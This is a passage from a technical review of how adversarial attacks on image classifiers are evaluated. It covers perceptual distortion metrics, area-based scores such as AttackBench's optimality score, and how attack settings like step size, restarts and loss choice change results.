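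Their evidence about appearance is weak. They compared example pictures themselves and did not ask raters. The EAD pictures also came from a weaker attack setting, with a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.8, whose examples transferred only 39.9% of the time, so they do not show what the examples behind the 99.6% result look like. PGD works within a fixed distortion budget and does not try to use less than that budget, so its ℓ1 distance overstates how much change a successful ℓ∞ attack needs.

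### What people noticed

Two behavioural studies from 2019 reject ℓp norms as a model of human perception but disagree about the alternatives. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* calls image-quality metrics a solid alternative. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* finds that the image-quality metric SSIM and distances based on deep networks do not fit human judgements either.

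The best result for LPIPS comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which tested several kinds of attack, including ones that warp or recolour the image. The AlexNet version of LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with how perceptible the changes were and did better than ℓ2.

Newer evidence is much less favourable. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) had 346 people rate images from six attacks that have no ℓp budget. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest difference was about 1.1, so all six failed.

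Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often, on 92% of images, but had the worst human rating, −1.69. AdvPP had the best rating, −0.52, but succeeded on only 8% of images.

Fazlija and colleagues also compared the human ratings of individual images with 15 automatic metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS. The most consistent metric, TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 for one attack and stayed below 0.3 for the other five. A ranking of the attacks that combined eight scores, including TOPIQ, was almost the reverse of the human ranking and put Natural Color Fool first. This reversal may partly reflect the number of images per attack, which was about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and about 240 for AdvPP. One of the eight scores, the Fréchet distance, compares whole sets of images, and *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns that a common version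 of it is sensitive to the number of images.

The two studies asked people different things, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.3. In the 2020 study, people saw the original and then the altered image, and judged whether the two were the same. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, people judged whether an image looked modified without seeing the original. SSIM and LPIPS measure the difference from the original, and an image with a convincing new background differs a lot from it but may still look real.

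Changes within a small ℓ∞ budget can go unnoticed. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked which one had been altered. At a budget of 4/255, they did no better than chance. The test covered only one kind of noise on 30 photographs, so it does not establish a general threshold.

### What detection software noticed

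Software can also detect a perturbation. In *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) tested which distortion measures are related to detection by MagNet and Squeezer, two programs that flag adversarial images. They ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in 222 configurations and kept the 18,062 images that fooled the classifier. They then trained a simple model to predict from the distortion measures alone whether each program would flag an image.

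| Measures given to the model | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Squeezer |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| ℓ2 | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| ℓ1 | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| PSNR-B (best single quality metric) | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality metrics | 93.6% | 94.9% |

PSNR-B, a version of mean squared error that adds a penalty for visible block edges, did better than any single norm. But using all four norms together helped much more than replacing one norm with one quality metric. Comparing the four norms with the eight quality metrics doesn't fully separate the two kinds of measure, because the quality metrics include mean squared error, which carries the same information as ℓ2.

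Puccetti and colleagues found that images with similar norms did not always produce the same outcome. A DeepFool image and an iterative gradient sign image had ℓ2 distances of 10.72 and 10.73 and almost equal ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, but both programs flagged only the gradient sign image.

The predictions were not always accurate for new attacks. When Puccetti and colleagues left the Carlini-Wagner attack out of the training data, accuracy on its images fell to 40% for MagNet and 32% for Squeezer. The study supports reporting several measures, but it did not include LPIPS or human raters, so it cannot show which measure matches human vision.

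### The case for keeping ℓp norms

Many researchers adopted ℓp norms without arguing for them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

There are better reasons to use these norms. Even Wang and Bovik, who criticise them, grant that they are simple and obey the usual rules of distance, such as the triangle inequality. Two laboratories that measure the same perturbation on the same scale get the same number, whereas LPIPS gives different numbers depending on whether it uses AlexNet or VGG. The exact distances for linear classifiers and the proofs for small networks also depend on having a simple formula for the allowed perturbations.

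An attacker can also exploit a learned metric. LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so it can itself be fooled by adversarial attacks. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* cites direct attacks on LPIPS and reports nine quality scores instead of relying on one. An attack that minimises LPIPS may find images that score well but still look wrong. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can't be exploited this way, because no value changes by more than 8/255 however the attacker found the perturbation. SSIM is a fixed formula, not a learned model, but an attack can still exploit the ways in which it differs from human vision.

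In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defends ℓ∞ in particular on different grounds. He argues that a distortion budget should rule out changes that alter an image's correct label, and that some norms do this badly. He found a 7 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 19.9 apart under ℓ1 but 0.996 apart under ℓ∞. Sharma and Chen's gentler EAD images had a mean ℓ1 distance of 19.2, so an ℓ1 budget large enough for a typical one would nearly allow an attacker to turn that 7 into a real 9. Goodfellow compared such pairs with a digit that had uniform noise added, and he notes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can perform better in other examples.

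These arguments support using norms to limit what an attacker may do, but they don't show that norms measure visibility well. An experimenter can therefore set the limit with a norm and report perceptual scores next to it.

### When a perceptual metric changes the winner

*Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) presents an attack that stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 while minimising a perceptual distance, either 1 − SSIM or LPIPS. A weight λ sets how much the perceptual distance counts. The attack is black-box, so it sees only the model's outputs, and each request for them is one query. Against a ResNet-50, every version of the attack succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs tested.

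| Version | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget only | 0.091 | 0.099 | 356 |
| Also minimises 1 − SSIM, searching for the best λ | 0.009 | 0.009 | 7,678 |
| Also minimises LPIPS, searching for the best λ | 0.015 | 0.005 | 6,694 |

Each version did best on the metric it minimised, as happened with the ℓp norms, but the improvement required about 20 times as many queries. Li and Chen also compared their attack with earlier ones. The table shows the results against Inception v3, with the attacks ordered by number of queries.

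| Attack | Success | Mean queries | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.7% | 237 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| SignHunter | 98.4% | 450 | 0.157 | 0.117 |
| NAttack | 99.5% | 524 | 0.133 | 0.212 |
| Li and Chen, λ = 10 | 98.7% | 731 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Bandits | 96.5% | 935 | 0.343 | 0.201 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 1,010 | 0.038 | 0.059 |
| Li and Chen, searching for the best λ | 100% | 7,311 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

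These attacks have similar success rates. Square Attack needs the fewest queries by a clear margin but has the worst LPIPS score, because it covers the image with visible stripes. The ranking also depends on the perceptual metric, since NAttack scores better than SignHunter on SSIM but worse on LPIPS.

Li and Chen also added the SSIM term to the earlier attacks. The attacks' ranking on SSIM changed very little. Square Attack improved only from 0.280 to 0.260, and SignHunter got worse. Most of these attacks used the same weight, λ = 10, so a better-chosen weight might have helped them more.

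Ten people also compared images from Li and Chen's attack with images from the other attacks, and judged Li and Chen's less distorted 82% of the time. But the test used the version that searches for λ, which made several times as many queries as any competitor with a reported count. The extra computation may therefore explain the raters' preference as much as the method does.

A perceptual metric is most likely to change which attack ranks best when the attacks succeed about equally often, spread their changes differently, and use budgets large enough for the changes to be visible. If two attacks produce similar noise, the metric mostly gives the same information as ε. In *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, mean LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.24 to 0.40 as ε goes from 8/255 to 16/255 to 32/255. If people cannot see either perturbation, a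 difference in SSIM or LPIPS does not show which attack they would notice.

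## How can attacks be scored without choosing one perturbation size?

Once an experimenter has chosen a distortion metric, comparing attacks by success rate still requires a value of ε. Suppose that a model classifies four images correctly, and that attacks A and B both make it misclassify all four, at these distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
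| 4 | 6 | 4 |

The success rates at different budgets are:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Attack B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Attack A leads at ε = 1 and 3 and attack B at ε = 2 and 4, so an experimenter who reports only one value of ε can make either attack the winner. The median distance is 3 for both, so it doesn't separate them. A fairer score would use the whole robustness curve, but different ways of turning a curve into a number can also rank the attacks differently.

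### Crossing curves in published results

The curves of real attacks cross too. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared the basic iterative method (BIM, another name for iterative gradient sign) with the momentum iterative attack (MIA), which also uses the direction of earlier steps. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, MIA succeeded more often at small distances and BIM at large ones. The curves crossed near 100% success, so BIM's lead beyond that point must have been small. Even so, two papers could test these attacks correctly at different distances and report opposite winners.

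Wu and colleagues trace such contradictions to three causes:

- Papers compare attacks at a few chosen points, although the curves cross.
- An attack may need different settings at different distances. Papers do not agree on whether to run it with one good setting throughout or to report the best result over many settings.
- Papers that do print whole curves have no standard way to draw them or to measure which is better.

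Their survey covers the papers that introduced 24 attacks. All these papers compared attacks at one or more points. Half also plotted curves, but none summarized a curve as a single number.

Rankings of defences also change with the perturbation size, ε. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2 at ten values of ε, and 17 moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places. These shifts are across a wide range of ε, and small differences can easily reorder models where most have nearly the same accuracy. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models that changed order solely at values of ε above the usual one.

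An experimenter can also fix a target accuracy instead of ε and measure the budget each attack needs to reach it. Sheatsley and colleagues did this in the MNIST test that ranked the Carlini-Wagner attack 69th, with a target of below 1%. Two other ℓ2 attacks in that test were DeepFool and FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a later attack that resembles DeepFool but also steps back towards the original image. Both had curves that dropped almost vertically, so they fooled the model on nearly every image with very small changes. But neither got accuracy below 1%, so both were counted as needing an infinite budget and ranked 136th and 137th out of 192.

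Sheatsley and colleagues call both attacks clearly superior and conclude that the threshold is a crude measure. An attack that succeeds on 98.5% of images with tiny changes misses the threshold, while one that succeeds on every image but needs large changes meets it. However, AttackBench places two DeepFool implementations among its five lowest-scoring ℓ2 entries on CIFAR-10, so this case does not show that DeepFool is strong in general.

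### From a curve to an area

The natural way to use every value of ε is to measure the area under the robustness curve. A stronger attack gives a smaller area.

A fixed-budget attack gives only one point on the curve per run. For these attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) both recommend a binary search for each image, which repeats the attack with larger or smaller budgets to find the smallest budget that works.

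The area has a simple meaning. With n images, each correctly classified image adds 1/n to the height of the curve until ε reaches the distance at which the attack succeeds. The image therefore contributes a strip of height 1/n and width d(x). If the measurement stops at an upper limit u, no strip can be wider than u, so

area up to u = the average of min(d(x), u) over all images.

The area is thus the mean distance, with every distance above u (and every failure) counted as u. For images that the model already gets wrong, d(x) is 0. In the example, the areas for several limits are:

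| Upper limit | Area for A | Area for B | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| 4 | 2.75 | 3 | A |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 6 | 3.25 | 3 | B |

Scoring by area avoids choosing a single ε, but the experimenter must choose an upper limit instead. A low limit leaves out part of the distance of 6 that A needs on the fourth image. With a limit of 6 or more, the areas equal the mean distances, and B scores better.

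*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image, and treats the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for attacks without a budget. But the mean is not finite if an attack fails on even one image. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares defences using an area, which it divides by the highest perturbation size considered to give a score from 0 to 1. The experimenter still has to choose that maximum.

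Wu and colleagues also choose a range, and they combine the area with a search over settings:

1. Choose the range of distances to compare, such as ℓ2 distances from 0 to 3 on MNIST.
2. Divide the range into r parts. They tried 5, 10 and 20.
3. Run each attack with many settings, and keep the result with the highest success rate in each part.
4. Fit a smooth curve through these results, or join them with straight lines.
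5. Compare the areas under the curves. These curves plot success instead of accuracy, so a larger area is better.

They keep the best result in each part because they assume that attackers can practise beforehand and learn which settings suit each distance. In their example, an attacker wants to fool an intrusion detection system. The changes must be small while security staff are watching but can be larger when the system runs unattended, and the attacker can use different settings for each situation.

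Suppose A and B are two settings of the same attack. Keeping the better setting at each perturbation budget ε gives success rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% at ε = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which neither setting achieves alone. The method therefore measures how well an attack can do when its user picks the best setting for each budget, so an attack tested with more settings has more chances to do well.

The fitted curve can introduce errors. When Wu and colleagues fitted polynomials of order three or four, some curves rose above 100% or fell below 0%. Order five avoided this in their tests, but they could find the best order only by trying several. Minimum-norm attacks do not need a fitted curve, because the exact curve can be computed from their distances.

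### How AttackBench computes its score

AttackBench replaces the hand-picked perturbation limit with one derived from the combined results of all the attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four ImageNet classifiers, including one undefended model for each dataset. The other CIFAR-10 models include one trained for provable robustness and one whose defence makes its gradients misleading. The other three ImageNet models were adversarially trained. The test images were the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 images from ImageNet.

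Each implementation attacks under one of the four norms, succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts the passes. After the last permitted pass, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, because many implementations return only their last one, which may be worse.

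For fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues use a search like the one described above. They run the attack ten times on each image, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until they have one of each, then narrowing the gap by binary search. For example, if an ℓ2 attack works whenever ε is at least 2.3, a search starting at 1 fails there and at 2, then succeeds at 4. Seven more runs narrow the threshold to between 2.297 and 2.313. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets only about 200.

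For each model and norm, AttackBench then computes the optimality score as follows.

1. For every image, take the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool. These distances give the pool's own robustness curve.
2. Set the upper limit ε₀ to the smallest ε at which the pool's accuracy reaches zero. This is the pool's distance on the hardest image.
3. Compute the area up to ε₀ under the attack's curve and under the pool's curve.
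4. Compare both areas with the rectangle ρ·ε₀, where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy:

   score = (ρ·ε₀ − area of the attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − area of the pool).

The rectangle is the area left by an attack that never succeeds within ε₀, because the model's accuracy then stays at ρ. The numerator is therefore the area that the attack removes, and the denominator is the area that the whole pool removes. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. (The published formula writes the accuracy as ρ(ε₀), but the text explains that it means accuracy on unaltered images, which Scionis and colleagues write as ρ(0).)

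If A and B are the only attacks in the pool, the pool's best distances in the example are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ε₀ = 4. The model classifies all four images correctly, so the rectangle's area is 1 × 4 = 4. The areas under the curves are 2.75 for A, 3 for B and 2.5 for the pool.

- Score of A = (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.83
- Score of B = (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) = 0.67

We can see where these scores come from by calculating how far below ε₀ each attack gets on each image:

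| Image | A | B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 6 |

A scores 5/6 and B scores 4/6, so A wins even though B has the lower mean distance. On the fourth image, B's distance is 4 and A's is 6, but B gets no credit for the difference. That image is the hardest, and ε₀ is the pool's distance on it, so no attack can get below ε₀ there. Easy images count for more because an attack can get further below ε₀ on them.

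The rectangle also makes scores comparable between models with different accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) notes that the area alone is not comparable between such models. Suppose we add a fifth image that the model gets wrong without any attack. The average now includes a distance of zero, so A's area falls from 2.75 to 2.2, although A has not improved. The rectangle also falls from 4 to 3.2 and the pool's area from 2.5 to 2, so A's score is still (3.2 − 2.2) / (3.2 − 2) = 0.83.

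Finally, AttackBench averages each attack's scores over the models for a dataset, which can hide large differences between models. For example, an ℓ0 version of PGD averages 67% on CIFAR-10, but its scores range from 43% on one model to 91% on another.

### A new attack can change the old scores

Attack C needs a distance of only 0.5 on the fourth image but fails on the other three. Adding it to the pool changes the best distances to 1, 2, 3 and 0.5, and lowers ε₀ from 4 to 3. The rectangle's area is now 3, and the pool's area is 6.5/4 = 1.625.

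| Attack | Area up to ε₀ = 3 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| C | 2.375 | – | 0.45 |

The distances for A and B are the same as before, but both scores have fallen and A's lead over B has disappeared. C now ranks first because its one success is much further below ε₀ than any of A's or B's, even though it fails on the other three images.

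C's success on the fourth image lowered the scores of A and B because it gave the pool a result that neither came close to matching. The new limit also changed how A and B compare with each other. On a single model, all attacks' scores use the same rectangle and denominator, so two attacks can only swap ranks if ε₀ changes. When AttackBench averages over several models, a stronger pool can also change the ranking without changing ε₀. If the pool removes more area on one model, the denominator grows there, so the differences between attacks on that model count for less in the average.

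A score of 0.83 therefore means only that the other attacks in the pool did not do much better, and the attack may still be far from the true minimum. An attack alone in its pool would score 1 if it succeeded on every image.

One result matters more in this example than it usually would, because there are only four images. With thousands of images, a single unusual success hardly changes the areas. However, ε₀ still depends on the hardest image. Suppose we add an image to the original test on which both A and B need a distance of 20. The limit rises from 4 to 20, and the scores become 0.96 for A and 0.97 for B. Both attacks now look nearly perfect, and B has moved ahead because A's distance of 6 on the fourth image now counts against it.

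The pools in AttackBench also differ in size. For CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues ran 6 implementations under ℓ0, 21 under ℓ1, 42 under ℓ2 and 33 under ℓ∞. For ImageNet, they left out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10 and ran 6 to 10 under each norm. A score of 0.95 is easier to reach against 6 implementations than against 42 if the larger pool contains stronger or more varied attacks. But many of the 42 are versions of the same attack from different libraries, so the number of implementations overstates the variety.

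When someone submits a new attack, AttackBench updates the pool's best distances and recalculates every score from stored results. This avoids rerunning the old attacks and keeps the reference as strong as possible. But scores taken from the ranking in different years may not be comparable, even for the same attack, so anyone who quotes a score should say which version of the pool it comes from.

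The alternative is to keep the pool fixed, as Scionis and colleagues do for a similar score that ranks defences. This score divides the area under each model's curve by the area under the best curve that the whole set of models achieves together. Scionis and colleagues publish the reference set so that everyone can compare new defences with the same models.

If we hold the pool fixed in the example, A and B keep their scores of 0.83 and 0.67. C gets 3.5 below the old limit of 4 on one image and nothing on the others, so it scores 3.5/6 = 0.58 and comes last instead of first. But a fixed pool goes out of date. An attack that matched the old pool on the first three images and C on the fourth would score 9.5/6 = 1.58, which is no longer a share of the best known result. A benchmark could report scores from both a fixed pool, to track progress over time, and an updated one, to show how far each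 attack is from the best results so far.

### What an area hides

Two attacks can have the same score and be useful for different purposes. For example, we can add attack D to the original pool of A and B. D succeeds on the first image at a distance of 1 and on the second at 2, but fails on the other two. It only matches the best distances already in the pool, so ε₀ stays at 4 and the scores of A and B do not change. D's two distances are 3 and 2 below this limit, so its score is (3 + 2)/6 ≈ 0.83, the same as A's.

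| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Attack B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Attack D | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No attack beats D at any ε below 3, but D is the worst of the three at ε = 4. D is better for testing a model against very small changes, and A is better for someone who wants an attack that rarely fails, but the score does not distinguish between them.

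An area-based score can also penalise attacks that are the best at only some budgets. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that their own score favours attacks that do well at every budget, but they regard this as an advantage because it separates attacks that always work well from those that sometimes do. That makes sense for choosing a general-purpose attack, but less sense for someone who will only test at small budgets. Scionis and colleagues similarly point out that, for defences, an area does not show whether a model is more robust to small or to large perturbations, so they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

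A narrower range helps only partly. If we stop at ε = 2, A has a smaller area than B (1.75 against 2) because A already succeeds on one image at ε = 1, but B succeeds on twice as many images at ε = 2. If an application fixes the budget at 2, the success rate at 2 is the right measure. The area is more useful when researchers want to compare attacks and have no reason to prefer a particular ε.

Papers usually address these problems by publishing the full curve beside the score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended such curves in 2019, partly because they help find mistakes. An attack with no limit on its perturbations should eventually succeed on every image, so a curve that levels off above zero suggests something is wrong with the attack or how the experimenter is using it. D's curve would level off at 50%, which its score of 0.83 does not show. Cinà and colleagues print the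 curves of the best attacks for each of their nine models and report each attack's success rate at unlimited ε next to its score. Scionis and colleagues print the curves of all 30 defences, coloured by score.

Readers can then see whether the choice of score matters. An attack whose curve is below another's at every ε has the smaller area whatever the limit, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on which budgets count. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* relies on curves in this way, but Cinà and colleagues object that readers have to compare them by eye. Ranking dozens of attacks on several models also requires a numerical score.

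Even the full curves are not enough to recalculate an optimality score, because they do not show which distance belongs to which image. Suppose B's distances on the four images were 4, 4, 2 and 2 instead of 2, 2, 4 and 4. B's curve would be the same, but the best distances for the pool of A and B would now be 1, 3, 2 and 2, the limit would fall to 3, and both attacks would score 0.5 instead of 0.83 and 0.67. The scores fall because A and B now do well on different images, so the pool is much better than either attack alone.

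Publishing each attack's distance for every image lets anyone draw the curves, calculate the success rate at any ε, set a different upper limit, or score the attacks against another pool. AttackBench stores each distance with a code computed from the image, so it can match results on the same image without distributing the images.

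## How much can an attack's settings change its result?

Robustness curves and optimality scores are calculated from the distances each attack found, which depend on the settings the user chose before running it. Cinà and colleagues complain that papers show new attacks beating older ones when the attacks were run with different settings and numbers of queries, which can unfairly favour one attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude.

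The table lists the main numerical settings of PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack (EAD).

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size or learning rate | The attack stops short | The attack jumps past good perturbations |
| Number of steps | The attack stops short | Only costs time |
| Restarts | The attack misses some adversarial examples | Only costs time |
| Penalty weight c | The model still answers correctly | The attack overshoots and needs more steps |
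| Confidence margin κ | (0 is right for measuring distance) | Distances come out too large |
| ℓ1 weight β | Larger ℓ1 distance | Larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances |

The loss function matters as well, but it has no low or high value.

### Step size

PGD under ℓ∞ moves every pixel value by a fixed step, so the number of steps times the step size limits how far any value can move. Suppose a user sets a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and runs 20 steps of 0.001 from the original image. No value can move more than 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, about two thirds of the budget, so an image whose nearest adversarial example is 0.025 away counts as robust. Raising the budget to 16/255 would not change the result, and the robustness curve would be flat from 0.02 onwards.

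A random start makes the error harder to notice. Each value then begins up to 0.031 above or below its original. Even if the gradient points the same way at every step, only the values that begin within 0.02 of the limit on the useful side reach it, about 32% of them. Another 18% begin so far on the wrong side of the original that they are still on that side after 20 steps.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with a small neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. In an earlier paper, they had found PGD weaker than the one-step attack, although repeating the step should make the attack stronger. They had run PGD for ten steps of 0.01 with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.30. In the 2026 paper, they varied the step size and measured the model's average accuracy over all the budgets.

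| Attack | Furthest ten steps can go | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of size ε | – | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beat the one-step attack only when ten steps could cover the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, partly because they mistakenly assume that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30 rather than 0.10. They consider the result specific to the way they scaled their data, but in attacks on images, too, the number of steps times the step size limits the total change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already advised that if an iterative attack does worse than a one-step attack, the user has often made a mistake with the iterative one.

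Steps can also be too large. If the loss peaks 0.01 above a value's starting point, a step of 0.01 reaches the peak, but steps of 0.03 overshoot it and then return to the start, over and over. *RAID* shows this effect for ten-step PGD against detectors of AI-generated images. It measures success by the relative fall in AUROC, a score for how well a detector separates real images from generated ones. At a budget of 8/255, steps of 0.01 reduced AUROC by 64.8%, steps of 0.03 by 57.6% and steps of 0.05 by 40.1%. At 16/255, steps of 0.03 worked best.

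Giving two attacks the same step size is therefore not always fair. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) compares three attacks on an intrusion detector. It first uses one step size for all three, so that tuning does not affect the comparison. It then uses each attack's best step size, because the best step size may differ between methods.

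### Number of steps

An attack that keeps its best result cannot do worse by continuing, so stopping early favours attacks that make quick early progress. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested six attacks that build adversarial examples on a different model from the target, first with a base number of steps and then with five times as many. Against an undefended target, the extra steps shrank the gap between the best and worst attacks from 15 percentage points to 6. Against a defended target, no attack gained much more than 3 points.

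*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling an attack's number of steps and checking that its success rate does not rise. This check would expose the error in the first example, because 40 steps of 0.001 cover the whole budget of 0.031. The paper says that attacks with access to the model's gradients generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255 at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Larger budgets and smaller steps require more steps, and in some cases researchers have needed a million.

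Some recent papers use fewer steps to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces the number from 100 to 40, arguing that an attack often fools the model on vulnerable images within a few steps. It acknowledges that the shorter attack misses some borderline images. Because it uses 40 steps for every model, their ranking may stay the same, but their robust accuracy is not directly comparable with results from 100 steps.

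### Restarts

Suppose that one run from a random starting point succeeds on an image with probability p, and that runs are independent. At least one of r runs then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. If p = 0.3, this probability is 83% for five runs and 97% for ten. An attack with p = 0.3 and ten runs would therefore look stronger than one with p = 0.8 and a single run.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that random starting points can reduce the distortion an attack needs by 10%, and that using at least ten is effective. It advises trying random starts at least once to check whether they change the result.

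Restarts seem to matter less for ranking models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use two kinds of attention mechanism. Three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate but did not change which kind was more vulnerable. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the rankings of 20 models with one restart and with five had a rank correlation above 0.97. Both papers gave every model the same number of restarts, so their results do not show that attacks can be compared reliably when one gets more restarts than another.

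Restarts can also be a better use of computation than longer runs. When Scionis and colleagues built their groups of attacks, an algorithm divided a fixed number of queries among the available runs, with at most 1,000 for each. In the largest ℓ∞ group, restarts received 8,700 of the 12,000 queries. Both versions of their minimum-norm PGD got only 700 queries for the first run, although the cap allowed 300 more. Under ℓ1, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) got only 100 for its first run. Scionis and colleagues say such shares are small because further optimisation rarely improves the perturbation.

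### Loss function

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, becomes almost flat when the model is confident in the correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by m logits, the slope of the loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at m = 0, about 0.007 at m = 5 and about two billionths at m = 20. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can still move until the entries are so small that the computer rounds them to 0.

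A margin loss uses the lead m itself, so its slope with respect to m has size 1 everywhere. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a margin loss because logits behave more linearly than probabilities, which makes the loss easier to optimise.

A loss can also reward the wrong thing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all the original papers had tested attacks designed for their own defence. In some of those tests, a better value of the loss did not mean that the attack was closer to success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Cross-entropy can have this problem when there are more than two classes. Suppose two perturbations of the same image give these probabilities:

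| Perturbation | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation, but only the second causes a misclassification. The margin loss ranks them correctly because the correct class's score minus the highest other score is negative only when the model is wrong.

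Cross-entropy is still useful. Scionis and colleagues' largest ℓ∞ group uses 3,200 queries on a version of PGD with cross-entropy and 4,300 on one with a rescaled margin loss. The algorithm included both, which suggests that neither loss alone was enough for every image.

The choice of optimiser also matters more for some models than for others. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary PGD with a version that uses Adam, which adapts the size of each step. Switching to Adam reduced the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST model under attack from 60.1% to 53.4%, but Mądry's CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 57.1% with either version.

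### Penalty weight and confidence margin

The Carlini-Wagner attack adds a penalty to the squared distance, with a weight c and a confidence margin κ. An input with a single value is enough to see what both settings do. Suppose that the correct class leads by m and that this lead falls by w for each unit of change δ. The attack then solves

minimise δ² + c·max(m − wδ, −κ).

With m = 1 and w = 2, the lead falls to zero at δ = 0.5. We count a tie as a misclassification, so this is the true smallest distance. When κ = 0, the expression before the boundary is δ² + c(1 − 2δ). Its slope is 2δ − 2c, which is zero at δ = c.

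- If c is below 0.5, the minimum is at δ = c. This is short of the boundary, so the attack fails.
- If c is at least 0.5, the expression keeps falling until δ = 0.5. Beyond that point the penalty is zero and further change only adds distance, so the attack returns 0.5.

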